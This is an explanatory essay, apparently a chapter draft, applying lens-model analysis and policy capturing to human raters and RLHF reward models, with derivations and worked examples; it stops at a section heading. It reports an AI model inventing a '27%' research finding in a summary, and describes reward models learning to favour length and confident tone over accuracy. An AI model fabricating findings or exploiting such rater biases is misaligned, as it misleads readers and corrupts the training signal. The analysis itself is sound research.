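# Lens-model analysis of human raters and the reward models trained on them

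## Raters, cues and reward models

Lens-model analysis studies how people use imperfect signs to judge things they cannot observe directly. The analyst records what a judge could see in each case, collects many judgments, and works out statistically how much each visible feature counted. Psychologists have used the method since the 1950s to study clinicians, weather forecasters, accountants and others. It also suits the people who rate the answers of AI systems and whose ratings help train those systems. Schwartz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that Google has thousands of such raters, and cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses people in the same way.

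Suppose a rater has a few minutes to choose between two chatbot summaries of a scientific paper they have not read. According to one, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. According to the other, the researchers held poetry workshops with two community groups and studied what the poems revealed about the participants' views of environmental change. The first summary looks better, but it is wrong. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude made the 27% claim in April 2026. Illingworth caught the error because he had written the paper, a qualitative study that never looked at memory. Had the paper been somebody else's, he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone, because the prose was good, the tone was confident, and a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

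A rater in this position wants to reward accuracy but has to judge it from cues. Anyone who trains an AI system on thousands of these ratings would want to know which cues raters use and how much weight they give each one.

### The lens model

Psychologists call the unobserved quantity the criterion and the visible signs cues. In the example, the criterion is whether a summary is accurate, and the cues include its tone, its length and the precise figure. The lens model describes how the criterion, cues and judgment are related. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked mainly on perception, compared the process to light passing through a convex lens, where rays scatter from one point, cross the lens at different places, and converge on a second point. The criterion is the first point, the cues lie across the lens, and the judgment is the second point. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf,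 2005) collects the passages in which Brunswik developed this image. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that he owed the analogy to his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik turned it into something measurable, as Heider had little interest in experiments or numbers.

In the lens model, a cue's validity is how strongly it correlates with the criterion across many cases, and its utilization is how strongly it correlates with the judge's decisions. The correlation between the judgments and the criterion is the judge's achievement. Achievement can be low because the cues are poor signs of the criterion, because the judge relies on the wrong ones, or because the judge uses the same cues inconsistently over time. Hammond and his colleagues later derived an equation that splits achievement into such parts. Cues also correlate with each other. A long answer is usually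 detailed too, so a judge can often use one cue when another is missing. Brunswik thought living things used this kind of substitution to cope with an unreliable world.

Brunswik held that in a well-adjusted perceiver, the order in which cues matter to the judgment should match the order of their validity, but the two orders can differ. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a clear mismatch in language models asked to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had almost no correlation with the truth (.03). The most valid single cue, the use of first-person pronouns (−.33), had no effect on their answers.

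### From perception to policy capturing

In perception, the criterion might be the true size of an object, and one cue might be the size of its image on the retina. Brunswik did not expect clinicians to take much interest, but he explains in *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956) that their lively response to the first edition prompted him to add a chapter on clinical applications. By then, his student Kenneth Hammond had applied the lens model to clinical work. In a 1955 paper, Hammond proposed that researchers think of the clinician as an instrument to be studied rather than as a reader of instruments. Dhami and Mumpower recount the paper's history in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018).

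The main evidence came from an experiment by one of Hammond's students. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was the patients' scores on an ordinary IQ test. A regression of IQ on the four most valid inkblot cues showed how well those cues predicted it, and a separate regression for each clinician showed how that clinician had used them. The clinicians' estimates had a median correlation of .47 with measured IQ, about the same as the best linear combination of the four cues (.479). The median correlation rose to .64 when the clinicians also had the patients' verbal responses. Some clinicians relied on cues with no validity, and others neglected valid ones.

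Hammond then tested how well the regressions predicted the clinicians' estimates. He fitted each clinician's regression on 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation was .85. A simple formula could therefore predict a clinician's estimates very well even though the clinician predicted IQ only moderately well, so a close fit to a judge is not by itself evidence that the judge is right.

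A companion study had clinicians predict from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. This time there was no objective outcome to compare the predictions with, so Hammond could examine only the judgment side of the lens, by comparing the regression of a medic's judgments with that of a psychologist's. This half-lens design, called policy capturing, became the most common one. The analyst estimates from a person's judgments how much weight each cue received, but does not test whether those weights are correct.

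A study of bail decisions illustrates the usual design. Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton sent 81 British court judges a set of 41 hypothetical cases, which varied on nine cues such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, included to check whether each judge decided consistently. Another seven were held out to test the fitted models. Afterwards the judges ranked the cues by importance, so that the researchers could compare these rankings with the importance implied by the judges' decisions.

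Purists object that a lens with one side missing is no longer Brunswik's, because he wanted to study the fit between a person and an environment. The objection is fair, and it applies with some force to raters of AI answers, because for many open-ended questions nobody has a trustworthy score of how good each answer was. Without that score, a study of raters can show what they reward but not whether they should reward it.

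### What a fitted model says about the judge

The standard model in policy capturing is a weighted sum. Each cue gets a number, each number gets a weight, and the total is the predicted judgment:

J = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

Here J is the judgment, the X's are the cue values and the w's are the weights. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to compare how organizations and language models weigh the same cues. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that we cannot tell from the fit whether a person really adds up weighted cues in their head. This is true even if the sum predicts their judgments perfectly, because different formulas can give identical results. For positive scores X and Y, for example, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY always equals X + Y, so we could not tell from the judgments which formula a judge had used.

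Hoffman called a regression model of a judge a *paramorphic* representation: it reproduces the judgments but is not meant to describe the thinking behind them. He borrowed the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. The formula correctly describes their composition but not their structure.

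In one of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and gave an elaborate account of his method. He said that extreme scores counted for more than middling ones and that certain scores mattered only in pairs. A model built from that account correlated .88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. By Hoffman's argument, this shows only that the sum reproduces the ratings at least as well, not that the psychologist was just adding up scores. Other researchers have since reproduced people's decisions with quite different models, some of which use a single cue, and Dhami and Mumpower quote Hammond's later admission that he had overemphasized regression as a model of how people combine information.

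### How a reward model is made

Chatbot developers need a training signal that indicates which answers are good, but they cannot write one down as a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets the signal from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction.

The raw material is a large set of comparisons. A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater marks the one they prefer. The developers then take a language model and attach a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. This is the reward model. At the start its numbers mean nothing. Training adjusts them until they predict the raters' choices, and the usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

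P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that the rater picks response A over response B. The reward model gives the two responses scores r_A and r_B, and exp is the exponential function. The formula follows from assuming that every response has some positive strength and that A wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) and simplifying gives the expression above.

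If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. As Lambert notes, a score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score.

For each comparison, training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores response A two points higher than response B. The penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment to the model. Developers commonly run through the data only once because further passes tend to make the model memorize the particular comparisons.

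The finished reward model then replaces the raters. It scores new responses from the chatbot in training, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because no person needs to look at these responses, the method is cheap to run at scale, but mistakes in the scores directly affect training.

In reinforcement learning, "policy" refers to the system being trained, here the chatbot, but in the psychology of judgment it refers to the rule a judge uses to turn cues into judgments. Using "policy" only for the judge's rule and calling the chatbot "the trained model" is the safest way to avoid confusion.

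### A model of the raters

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a response's strength is its tendency to win comparisons, whatever the reason, and there is no term for accuracy. If most raters would pick the summary with the invented 27%, a reward model that fits them well will score that summary higher. Similarly, Hammond's regressions modeled the clinicians' judgments rather than the patients' IQ.

| | Hammond's clinicians | Raters of AI answers |
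|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Score on an IQ test | Quality of the answer, often unmeasured |
| Cues | Four features of inkblot responses | Length, tone, apparent correctness and others |
| Judgment | Estimate of the patient's intelligence | Choice between two answers |
| Fitted model | One regression for each clinician | Usually one reward model for many raters |

The likeness is closest in the simplified case where a reward model's score is just a weighted sum of cues. The difference r_A − r_B is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses on each cue, and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to policy capturing with choices in place of ratings. Some work on reward modeling already describes preferences in this way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) represents a comparison as a list of quality dimensions, each with a weight that depends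 on the context. Its examples include both factual accuracy and response length. A lens-model analysis would separate the two, since a rater can see how long an answer is but often has to guess whether it is accurate.

Real reward models take in the whole text rather than a list of cues, so an analyst has to work out afterwards what drives the scores. They also pool the judgments of raters whom a psychologist would model separately. Hoffman's warning applies to them too, in that a reward model may predict raters' choices without resembling the way raters make those choices.

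Researchers have begun to combine the two literatures. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the lens model and policy capturing to study 1,396 people who said what they valued in AI responses and then rated more than 29,000 responses in total.

If a reward model is a kind of captured policy, then some old questions about judges also apply to raters. One is whether raters know their own weights. Companies write guidelines and run surveys on the assumption that people can report what they care about, but a rater may sincerely say that accuracy matters most while rewarding length. Another is whether raters apply their weights consistently. If a rater would choose differently on seeing the same pair again, the label used to train the reward model is partly due to chance.

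A model of a rater can do better than the rater, even though it learns only from the rater's own verdicts, because a fitted rule always gives the same answer for the same cues and people do not. Psychologists use the term "judgmental bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with such a model. The term is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data to estimate uncertainty, and to bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, which updates one estimate from another. Consistency does not correct every error, however. If the rater gives too much weight to a confident tone, the model can do so every time.

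## The equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts

Two raters can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. One may reliably prefer long answers, while the other looks for the right things but weighs them differently from one answer to the next. Their achievement could be identical. The equation that Hammond and his colleagues derived in 1964 tells such cases apart, and the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year. Tucker's version became the standard lens model equation:

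r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. Predictability, R_e, is the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the criterion. Linear consistency, R_s, is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. The subscripts e and s stand for "environment" and "subject". Matching, G, is the correlation between the weighted sum that best predicts the criterion and the one that best predicts the judgments. Residual agreement, C, is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

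### Deriving the equation

Take a set of answers for which the analyst knows both the criterion Y and the rater's judgment J, and rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between them is then just the average of Y × J. Now regress Y on the cues, and regress J on the same cues. Each regression splits its variable into a prediction and a residual:

Y = Ŷ + u
J = Ĵ + v

Since Y has variance 1, its predictable part Ŷ has variance R_e² and the residual u has the rest, 1 − R_e². In the same way Ĵ has variance R_s² and v has variance 1 − R_s². Multiplying out the product gives four averages:

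r_a = mean(Ŷ·Ĵ) + mean(Ŷ·v) + mean(u·Ĵ) + mean(u·v)

The two middle averages are zero because least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues, including Ŷ and Ĵ. This is why both regressions must use the same list of cues. The other two averages are covariances, and a covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviations of Ŷ and Ĵ are R_e and R_s, so the first average is G·R_e·R_s. The standard deviations of u and v are √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²), so the last average is C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

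Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a mathematical identity. It holds for any judge and any set of cases, even if the judge doesn't combine the cues as a weighted sum. Experiments can therefore measure the size of its terms but can't refute it.

### What a low value means for a rater

If R_e is low, the cues are poor signs of quality, and no way of weighting them would help much. When C is zero, achievement cannot exceed R_e. With the invented 27%, for example, further training would not have helped a rater, but a copy of the paper would have, because it would have added a better cue.

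A low G means the rater consistently follows a wrong rule, such as rewarding length or confidence more than they deserve. Collecting more ratings from the same person does not remove this error, because the person makes it every time.

A low R_s is harder to interpret. It is often a sign of inconsistency, which is how psychologists usually read it, but it can also occur when a rater applies a stable rule that is not a weighted sum or relies on a cue that nobody measured. Showing the rater the same answers again and measuring repeat agreement helps to distinguish these cases from real inconsistency.

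A C near zero means only that the rater's departures from their own weighted sum are unrelated to quality, which is not a fault. A positive C suggests that the rater notices something valid that the analyst's list omits, perhaps a contradiction between two paragraphs. The square roots limit how much this can add to achievement. When R_e and R_s are both 0.8, the product of the square roots is 0.36, so a C of 0.3 raises achievement by only 0.11.

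### A rater who likes long answers

Suppose an analyst measures two uncorrelated cues in each answer, signs of correctness (X₁), such as working that checks out, and length (X₂). Each cue has a standard deviation of 1. Of the two, only X₁ predicts quality, but the rater weighs both equally. The weighted sum for quality is then proportional to X₁, and the rater's is proportional to X₁ + X₂. X₁ and X₁ + X₂ have a covariance of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and √2, so their correlation, G, is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If R_e and R_s are both 0.8 and C is zero, achievement is 0.71 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.45.

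| Change to the rater | G | R_s | Achievement | Picks the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Perfect consistency, same weights | 0.71 | 1 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Correct weights, same inconsistency | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |

The last column converts achievement into the chance that a rater picks the better of two answers, which is the kind of choice reward models learn from. This chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r_a)/π, assuming that judgments and quality follow a joint normal distribution and that the rater picks whichever answer they would score higher.

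Correcting the weights helps this rater more than removing the inconsistency, because G is further below 1 than R_s is. Because the terms multiply, making both improvements adds 0.35 to achievement, which is more than the sum of the 0.19 and 0.11 they add separately. Even the perfect rater in the bottom row is wrong about one pair in five, because the cues do not fully predict quality.

### Why roughly right weights do well

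Half of this rater's weight goes to a cue that has nothing to do with quality, and yet G is still 0.71. Smaller errors in the weights hardly matter at all. Suppose the correct weights were 0.7 for correctness signs and 0.3 for length, and the rater used 0.5 for each. For weights a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, and a correlation ρ between the cues, the two weighted sums correlate

[a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ρ(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)] / √[(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂)(b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂)]

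With uncorrelated cues, G is 0.50/√(0.58 × 0.50), or 0.93. If the cues correlate 0.5, it rises to 0.75/√(0.79 × 0.75), or 0.97. Both weighted sums go up when either cue goes up, so they rank most answers alike, and how the weight is split between the cues matters even less when the cues are correlated. The signs of the weights do have to be right, because a rater who penalized length, using 0.5 and −0.5, would have a G of only 0.37 with uncorrelated cues.

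This insensitivity is one reason to doubt that people weigh cues finely. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) recounts Gigerenzer and Kurz's argument that nobody would bother to weigh cues carefully if equal weights or a simple rule of thumb predicted about as well.

It also means that a high G is weak evidence of correct weights. If length and correctness signs correlated 0.5 in the running example, G would rise from 0.71 to 0.87 even though the rater had not changed. If a chatbot then started to write longer answers that were no more correct, the correlation would disappear and G would fall back to 0.71. G therefore depends on both the rater and the set of answers, so an analyst who wants to know about the rater alone has to look at the weights.

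### How large the terms usually are

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the equation's terms from five decades of experiments. They found some 200 works that might report these terms and kept the 78 that reported all or nearly all of them, leaving out studies without a criterion and studies of averaged judgments. Many papers covered more than one task, so the final set had 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges making 88 judgments each, and almost 320,000 judgments in total. The data are averages across the judges in each environment, so readers can learn little from them about how much individual judges differ. Where a paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth usually assumed it was zero.

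| Environments | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| No practice trials | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

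These averages come from the 2007 working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a revised set of 249 environments from 86 papers. Its averages for tasks without practice trials differ slightly, at 0.41 for achievement and 0.63 for G.

Putting the overall means into the equation gives 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or 0.51, plus about 0.02 for the term with C, for a total of 0.53. The mean achievement was 0.55. The two differ because the equation holds within each set of judgments, not for averages across many sets. When two quantities tend to be high together, the average of their product exceeds the product of their averages. G and R_s correlated 0.42 across environments, so judges who had better weights also tended to apply them more consistently. That correlation accounts for about half of the gap. The rest comes from weaker correlations among the other terms,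 from environments that lacked one term or another, and from rounding.

Judges weighted cues less well in environments with more than three of them, where G dropped from 0.88 to 0.71. Their consistency, R_s, was about the same in all three groups. An AI answer has far more than three cues, so the running example's G of 0.71 is not especially pessimistic.

Most of these experiments gave the judge a list of cue values, whereas raters have to find the cues in the text. Having to find them seems to be an advantage. Among environments with more than three cues, achievement averaged 0.62 when judges had to identify or infer the cues and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. Judges who found their own cues matched the environment better (0.80 against 0.67) but were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83). Judges had to find the cues in only 27 environments, which may have differed from the other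 67 in other ways.

Judges' average achievement was highest, at 0.66, where all the cues deserved equal weight, and lowest, at 0.51, where each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones combined. Rating AI answers for accuracy is probably closer to the harder case, since no amount of polish should make up for a false claim.

Experts did no better than novices, and their G was lower. But they faced less predictable tasks, and their higher C suggests that they used information the investigators had not measured. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for predictability and C, experts and novices did not differ in achievement or G, and experts were more consistent. These results are not a reason to stop hiring expert raters, because the comparison is mostly between different people doing different tasks, and a chemist checking a chemistry answer may see cues that a novice cannot.

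### Which feedback helps judges learn

In 186 of the environments, judges could learn over several blocks of trials. Where Karelaia and Hogarth had figures for both the first and last blocks, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41. They distinguished three main kinds of feedback: outcome feedback, which gives the correct value after a judgment; cognitive feedback, which describes the judge's own weights; and task information, which describes how the cues relate to the criterion.

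Judges who received task information improved G·R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the judge, by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.17 for outcome feedback and 0.28 for no feedback. They had started lower and so had more room to improve, but a modest advantage of around 0.1 remained after controlling for starting level. This advantage did not appear in separate regressions on achievement itself. Neither outcome feedback nor cognitive feedback had a detectable effect. Earlier experiments cited by Karelaia and Hogarth had found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it may even hinder judges.

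A likely explanation is that one outcome carries little information when the cues are imperfect. In the running example, 36% of the variation in quality is unrelated to either cue, so a rater who correctly ignores length will still sometimes see long answers turn out better than expected. Outcome feedback would tell raters after each comparison which answer was right. This evidence suggests it would be more useful to tell them that length had almost no relation to accuracy across a thousand checked answers.

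### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Random error in either variable weakens the correlation between them. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), argued that earlier reviews had underestimated judges for this reason. The core of their correction is a standard formula:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of judgments × reliability of criterion)

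Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. If judgments have a reliability of 0.78 and the criterion is free of error, an observed correlation of 0.39 becomes 0.39/√0.78, or 0.44. The full method also corrects for small samples and for continuous variables that studies had split into two categories. Many studies reported no reliability, so the meta-analysis used values from other sources, such as 0.73 for medical judgments, or assumed 0.90.

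Kaufmann and colleagues covered 49 tasks from 31 studies and excluded any in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. Partly because of this exclusion, their uncorrected achievement of 0.39 is well below Karelaia and Hogarth's overall average and close to their figure for tasks without practice. Raters who seldom find out whether an answer was right are in much the same position as these judges. The correction raised achievement from 0.39 to 0.45, G from 0.63 to 0.77, R_s from 0.77 to 0.85 and R_e from 0.73 to 0.81. Kaufmann and colleagues left out C because it is usually small.

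The corrected terms multiply to 0.53, clearly more than the corrected achievement of 0.45, whereas the uncorrected terms multiply to 0.35, slightly less than the uncorrected achievement of 0.39. Some of the mismatch may arise because the averages come from slightly different sets of tasks, but the correction probably also counts some error twice. With enough cases, random error in the judgments lowers R_s but does not affect G, so G needs little correction for it.

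The corrected figure estimates how accurate judges would be without random error, which interests a psychologist studying their knowledge. But a reward model learns from the ratings people actually gave, including the error, so the relevant figure for it is the uncorrected one.

### What the equation cannot separate

The terms depend on which cues the analyst measured. If the analyst in the running example had recorded only the signs of correctness, the weighted sums for quality and for the rater would both be proportional to that single cue, so G would be 1. The rater's preference for length would become part of the residual, and R_s would drop from 0.8 to 0.57. Achievement would still be 0.45, but the same rater would now seem to have perfect weights and poor consistency. A developer who believed this would collect more ratings to average out the noise, but the extra ratings would only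 measure the preference for length more precisely, not remove it.

The linear form causes a similar problem. If quality peaks at a medium length and the rater knows it, a weighted sum cannot represent the rule, and the rater's skill is counted in C. The analyst can add squared length as another cue, but only after suspecting that the relationship is curved. The regressions also assume one fixed set of weights for all cases. Scholten and colleagues object that people shift between cues as they learn and as different cues become available, which is what Brunswik wanted to explain. Karelaia and Hogarth concede the point.

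The equation also requires a criterion. Policy capturing, which has none, yields R_s and the rater's weights but not G, R_e, C or achievement. If an expert's ratings serve as the criterion, achievement measures agreement with the expert, and a shared preference for long answers will raise G even if longer answers aren't better. Researchers can instead study raters on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, but the results may not carry over to other questions. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of written cases with their assessments of simulated patients. The nurses were equally consistent with both, but G and accuracy were lower for the simulated patients.

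## Estimating cue weights from ratings

Policy capturing requires no criterion. Psychologists developed it mainly for judges who give each case a number, but it needs only a small change for raters who choose between two answers.

### From cues to weights

The analyst starts by listing cues that might matter, usually after interviewing people who do the task or reading earlier studies. For AI answers the list might include length, formatting, tone, visible errors and agreement with the user's opinion. Each cue needs a rule for turning it into a number, such as a word count for length.

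The analyst next collects cases, either by sampling real answers or by writing answers with chosen cue values. Each judge then evaluates many of them. It helps to show some cases twice, so the analyst can calculate repeat agreement, and to randomize which answer of a pair appears on the left.

The analyst then fits a separate regression for each judge, with the judgments as the outcome and the cues as predictors, because pooling the data can hide disagreement. If half the raters like jokes in an answer and the other half dislike them just as much, the pooled weight on jokes is zero, even though jokes affect every rater's judgments.

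When each rater has made too few judgments for a separate regression, a multilevel model can estimate all the raters' weights together. It treats rater j's weight on cue k as a group average plus a personal deviation, β_jk = μ_k + u_jk, which pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the average. Suppose the average weight on length is 0.4, true weights vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one rater's own data give 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. The model keeps 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²), or 31%, of that rater's deviation from the average, so its estimate is 0.58. *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling* describes an alternative for relating the weights to other rater characteristics, such as expertise, that also allows for measurement error.

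A regression with many cues can fit chance patterns in the data, so the analyst should finally test it on judgments that were not used to fit it. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, calls this the true test for choosing between models of a judge. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) say in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* that researchers often recommend this test but rarely run it.

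### Choices between two answers

For paired answers, the outcome is which answer the rater picked, and the predictors are the differences between the answers on each cue:

logit P(A preferred) = Σ β_k(x_Ak − x_Bk)

Here x_Ak is the value of cue k in answer A, β_k is the weight on that cue, and the logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)). The equation is a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear score. If each answer's score is r = Σ β_k x_k, the right-hand side equals r_A − r_B, and solving for the probability gives the usual Bradley–Terry formula. Standard logistic regression minimizes the same loss as reward-model training, so an analyst who fits one is training a very small reward model with readable weights.

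Anything the two answers share cancels out of the equation. The topic of the prompt, for example, can't have its own weight, but it can change the weight on another cue if the analyst adds an interaction term. The equation also has no constant unless the analyst includes one to detect a habit of picking the answer on the left.

Suppose we estimate the weights below from a rater's past choices. The rater now compares a long, confident answer that has an error with a short, tentative one that doesn't.

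| Cue | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Contribution to r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | −0.9 per error | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Length | 0.3 per 100 words | 350 words | 150 words | +0.6 |
| Confident tone | 0.5 if present | Yes | No | +0.5 |

A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.45, a difference of 0.2, so the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 55%. Cutting A to 150 words would lower that probability to 40%.

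These weights are in different units, so one way to compare them is by their ratio. For this rater, 300 extra words make up for one visible error. Ratios are also the safest way to compare raters, because inconsistency shrinks all of a rater's logistic weights by the same factor. A less consistent rater with the same priorities might have weights half as large, and would pick A 52% of the time.

Another way is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the differences on that cue. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for errors and 200 words for length, the standardized weights are −0.45 and 0.6, so length accounts for more of the variation in choices. But that result depends on the set of answers. If they were all about the same length, the standardized weight on length would be close to zero. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (Lane, Murphy and Marques, 1982) argues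 for the unstandardized weight because it does not change with the correlations among the cues. The unstandardized weight describes the rater better, while the standardized weight shows how much a cue mattered in one dataset.

### Real cases or constructed ones

Many researchers build their cases with a factorial design, which combines every level of each cue with every level of the others. Three lengths, two tones and the presence or absence of an error would give 12 versions of an answer. This design makes the cues uncorrelated, so the regression can easily separate their effects.

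Brunswik objected that such designs combine cues in ways that never occur naturally and destroy the relationships among cues that people have learned to rely on. He proposed representative design, in which the researcher samples cases at random from the environment that the conclusions are meant to cover. Dhami and colleagues describe his 1944 study, in which an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, in 180 situations.

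Hammond later argued that researchers could construct their cases as long as they preserved the ranges of the real cues and the correlations among them. He and his colleagues did this when they had 21 engineers judge the safety of 40 highways, with most of the cue values taken from highway records. But Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in Brunswik's own tradition that used constructed cases. Of these, 33 used a factorial design, and none of the 33 screened out unrealistic combinations of cue values.

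The evidence is mixed on whether representative and unrepresentative cases yield different weights. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that had compared the two. In one, three cues had a statistically significant effect on the bail that San Diego judges set in hypothetical cases, but only one did in real hearings. In another, labor arbitrators ranked the comparable cues in the same order in hypothetical and real disputes. In a third, students rated how likely they were to buy various cars, and two of the cues had different weights in the two sets of cases. The resulting models still predicted new ratings equally well, as expected when roughly right weights do nearly as well as exact ones.

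Researchers who study AI raters can easily construct realistic cases, since a person or a language model can edit a real answer to change one property. For example, in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji built a set of deliberately flawed machine-written answers to study how crowd workers, experts and language models judge them. A sensible approach is to estimate weights from a random sample of the answers the reward model will score, then use pairs of original and edited answers to check the cues that seem to matter most.

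### How many judgments are enough

For ratings, the standard error of a weight is

SE(b) = (s_J/s_X) · √[(1 − R_s²) / ((1 − R_X²)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_J and s_X are the standard deviations of the judgments and the cue, R_s is linear consistency, m is the number of cases, and k is the number of cues. R_X² is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues can predict. If R_X² is 0.5, the analyst needs about twice as many cases to get the same precision as with uncorrelated cues.

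Beckstead cites Thomas Stewart's rule of thumb of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and Ray Cooksey's view that 80 or 90 might be better. Stewart also noted that most judges can make 40 to 75 judgments an hour, so one session is often enough.

Choices between two answers contain less information than ratings. When most choices are close calls and the differences on a cue have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the cue's logistic weight is about 2/√m, where m is the number of comparisons. A weight of 0.24 means that a one-unit difference on the cue turns an even choice into a 56% preference. An analyst would need about 540 comparisons from one rater to have an 80% chance of detecting that weight at the usual 5% significance level. That is 7 to 14 hours of work at Stewart's pace, and probably more if the answers are long.

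This is why most analyses of AI preference data pool the raters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who had only about 21 rated responses per person, recovered individual weights only weakly.

When samples are small, researchers also often conclude wrongly that a judge ignored a cue because its weight was not significant. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe a drug, the average number of cues "used" was 2.4 at a significance threshold of .05, 1.9 at .01 and 1.0 at .001. Beckstead also re-examined an experiment in which seven livestock judges had apparently used 10.1 cues on average when rating pigs described on paper, but only 0.9 when rating pigs in photographs. Each judge had made 128 judgments from the descriptions and 16 from the photographs. Many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of the photographs, but 16 judgments were too few for these relationships to reach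 significance, and too few to show that the stronger relationships were real.

### Correlated, missing and mismeasured cues

When two cues almost always occur together, regression can't reliably separate their effects on the ratings. The estimated weights become unstable, and when one is too high, the other tends to be too low. The analyst can report the combined effect of both cues, or construct cases in which one cue occurs without the other.

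Leaving out a cue is more dangerous because the results may look stable. For example, a rater might judge 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The rater picks the correct answer 80% of the time and ignores length, but the correct answer is longer in 70 of the pairs.

| | Pairs | Rater picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is correct | 70 | 56 |
| Shorter answer is correct | 30 | 6 |
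| All pairs | 100 | 62 |

An analyst who records only length will see that the longer answer wins 62% of the time. If the length difference is coded as +1 or −1, its weight is ln(62/38), or 0.49. Adding correctness as a second cue reduces the weight on length to zero and gives correctness a weight of ln(80/20), or 1.39.

Adding the missing cue solves the problem only if the analyst can measure it well. Analysts now often have a language model code the cues, because paying people to label thousands of answers for two dozen properties would be too expensive. If the language model misidentifies the correct answer in one pair out of five, regardless of length, the estimated weight on correctness is 0.69, half its true value, and the weight on length is 0.37. Three quarters of the spurious length effect remains even though the regression includes correctness.

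A coder can also be biased. If it tends to label longer answers as more informative, its informativeness labels partly measure length. Checking a sample of its labels by hand would show how often it is wrong and whether its mistakes depend on length.

### When a weight is a causal effect

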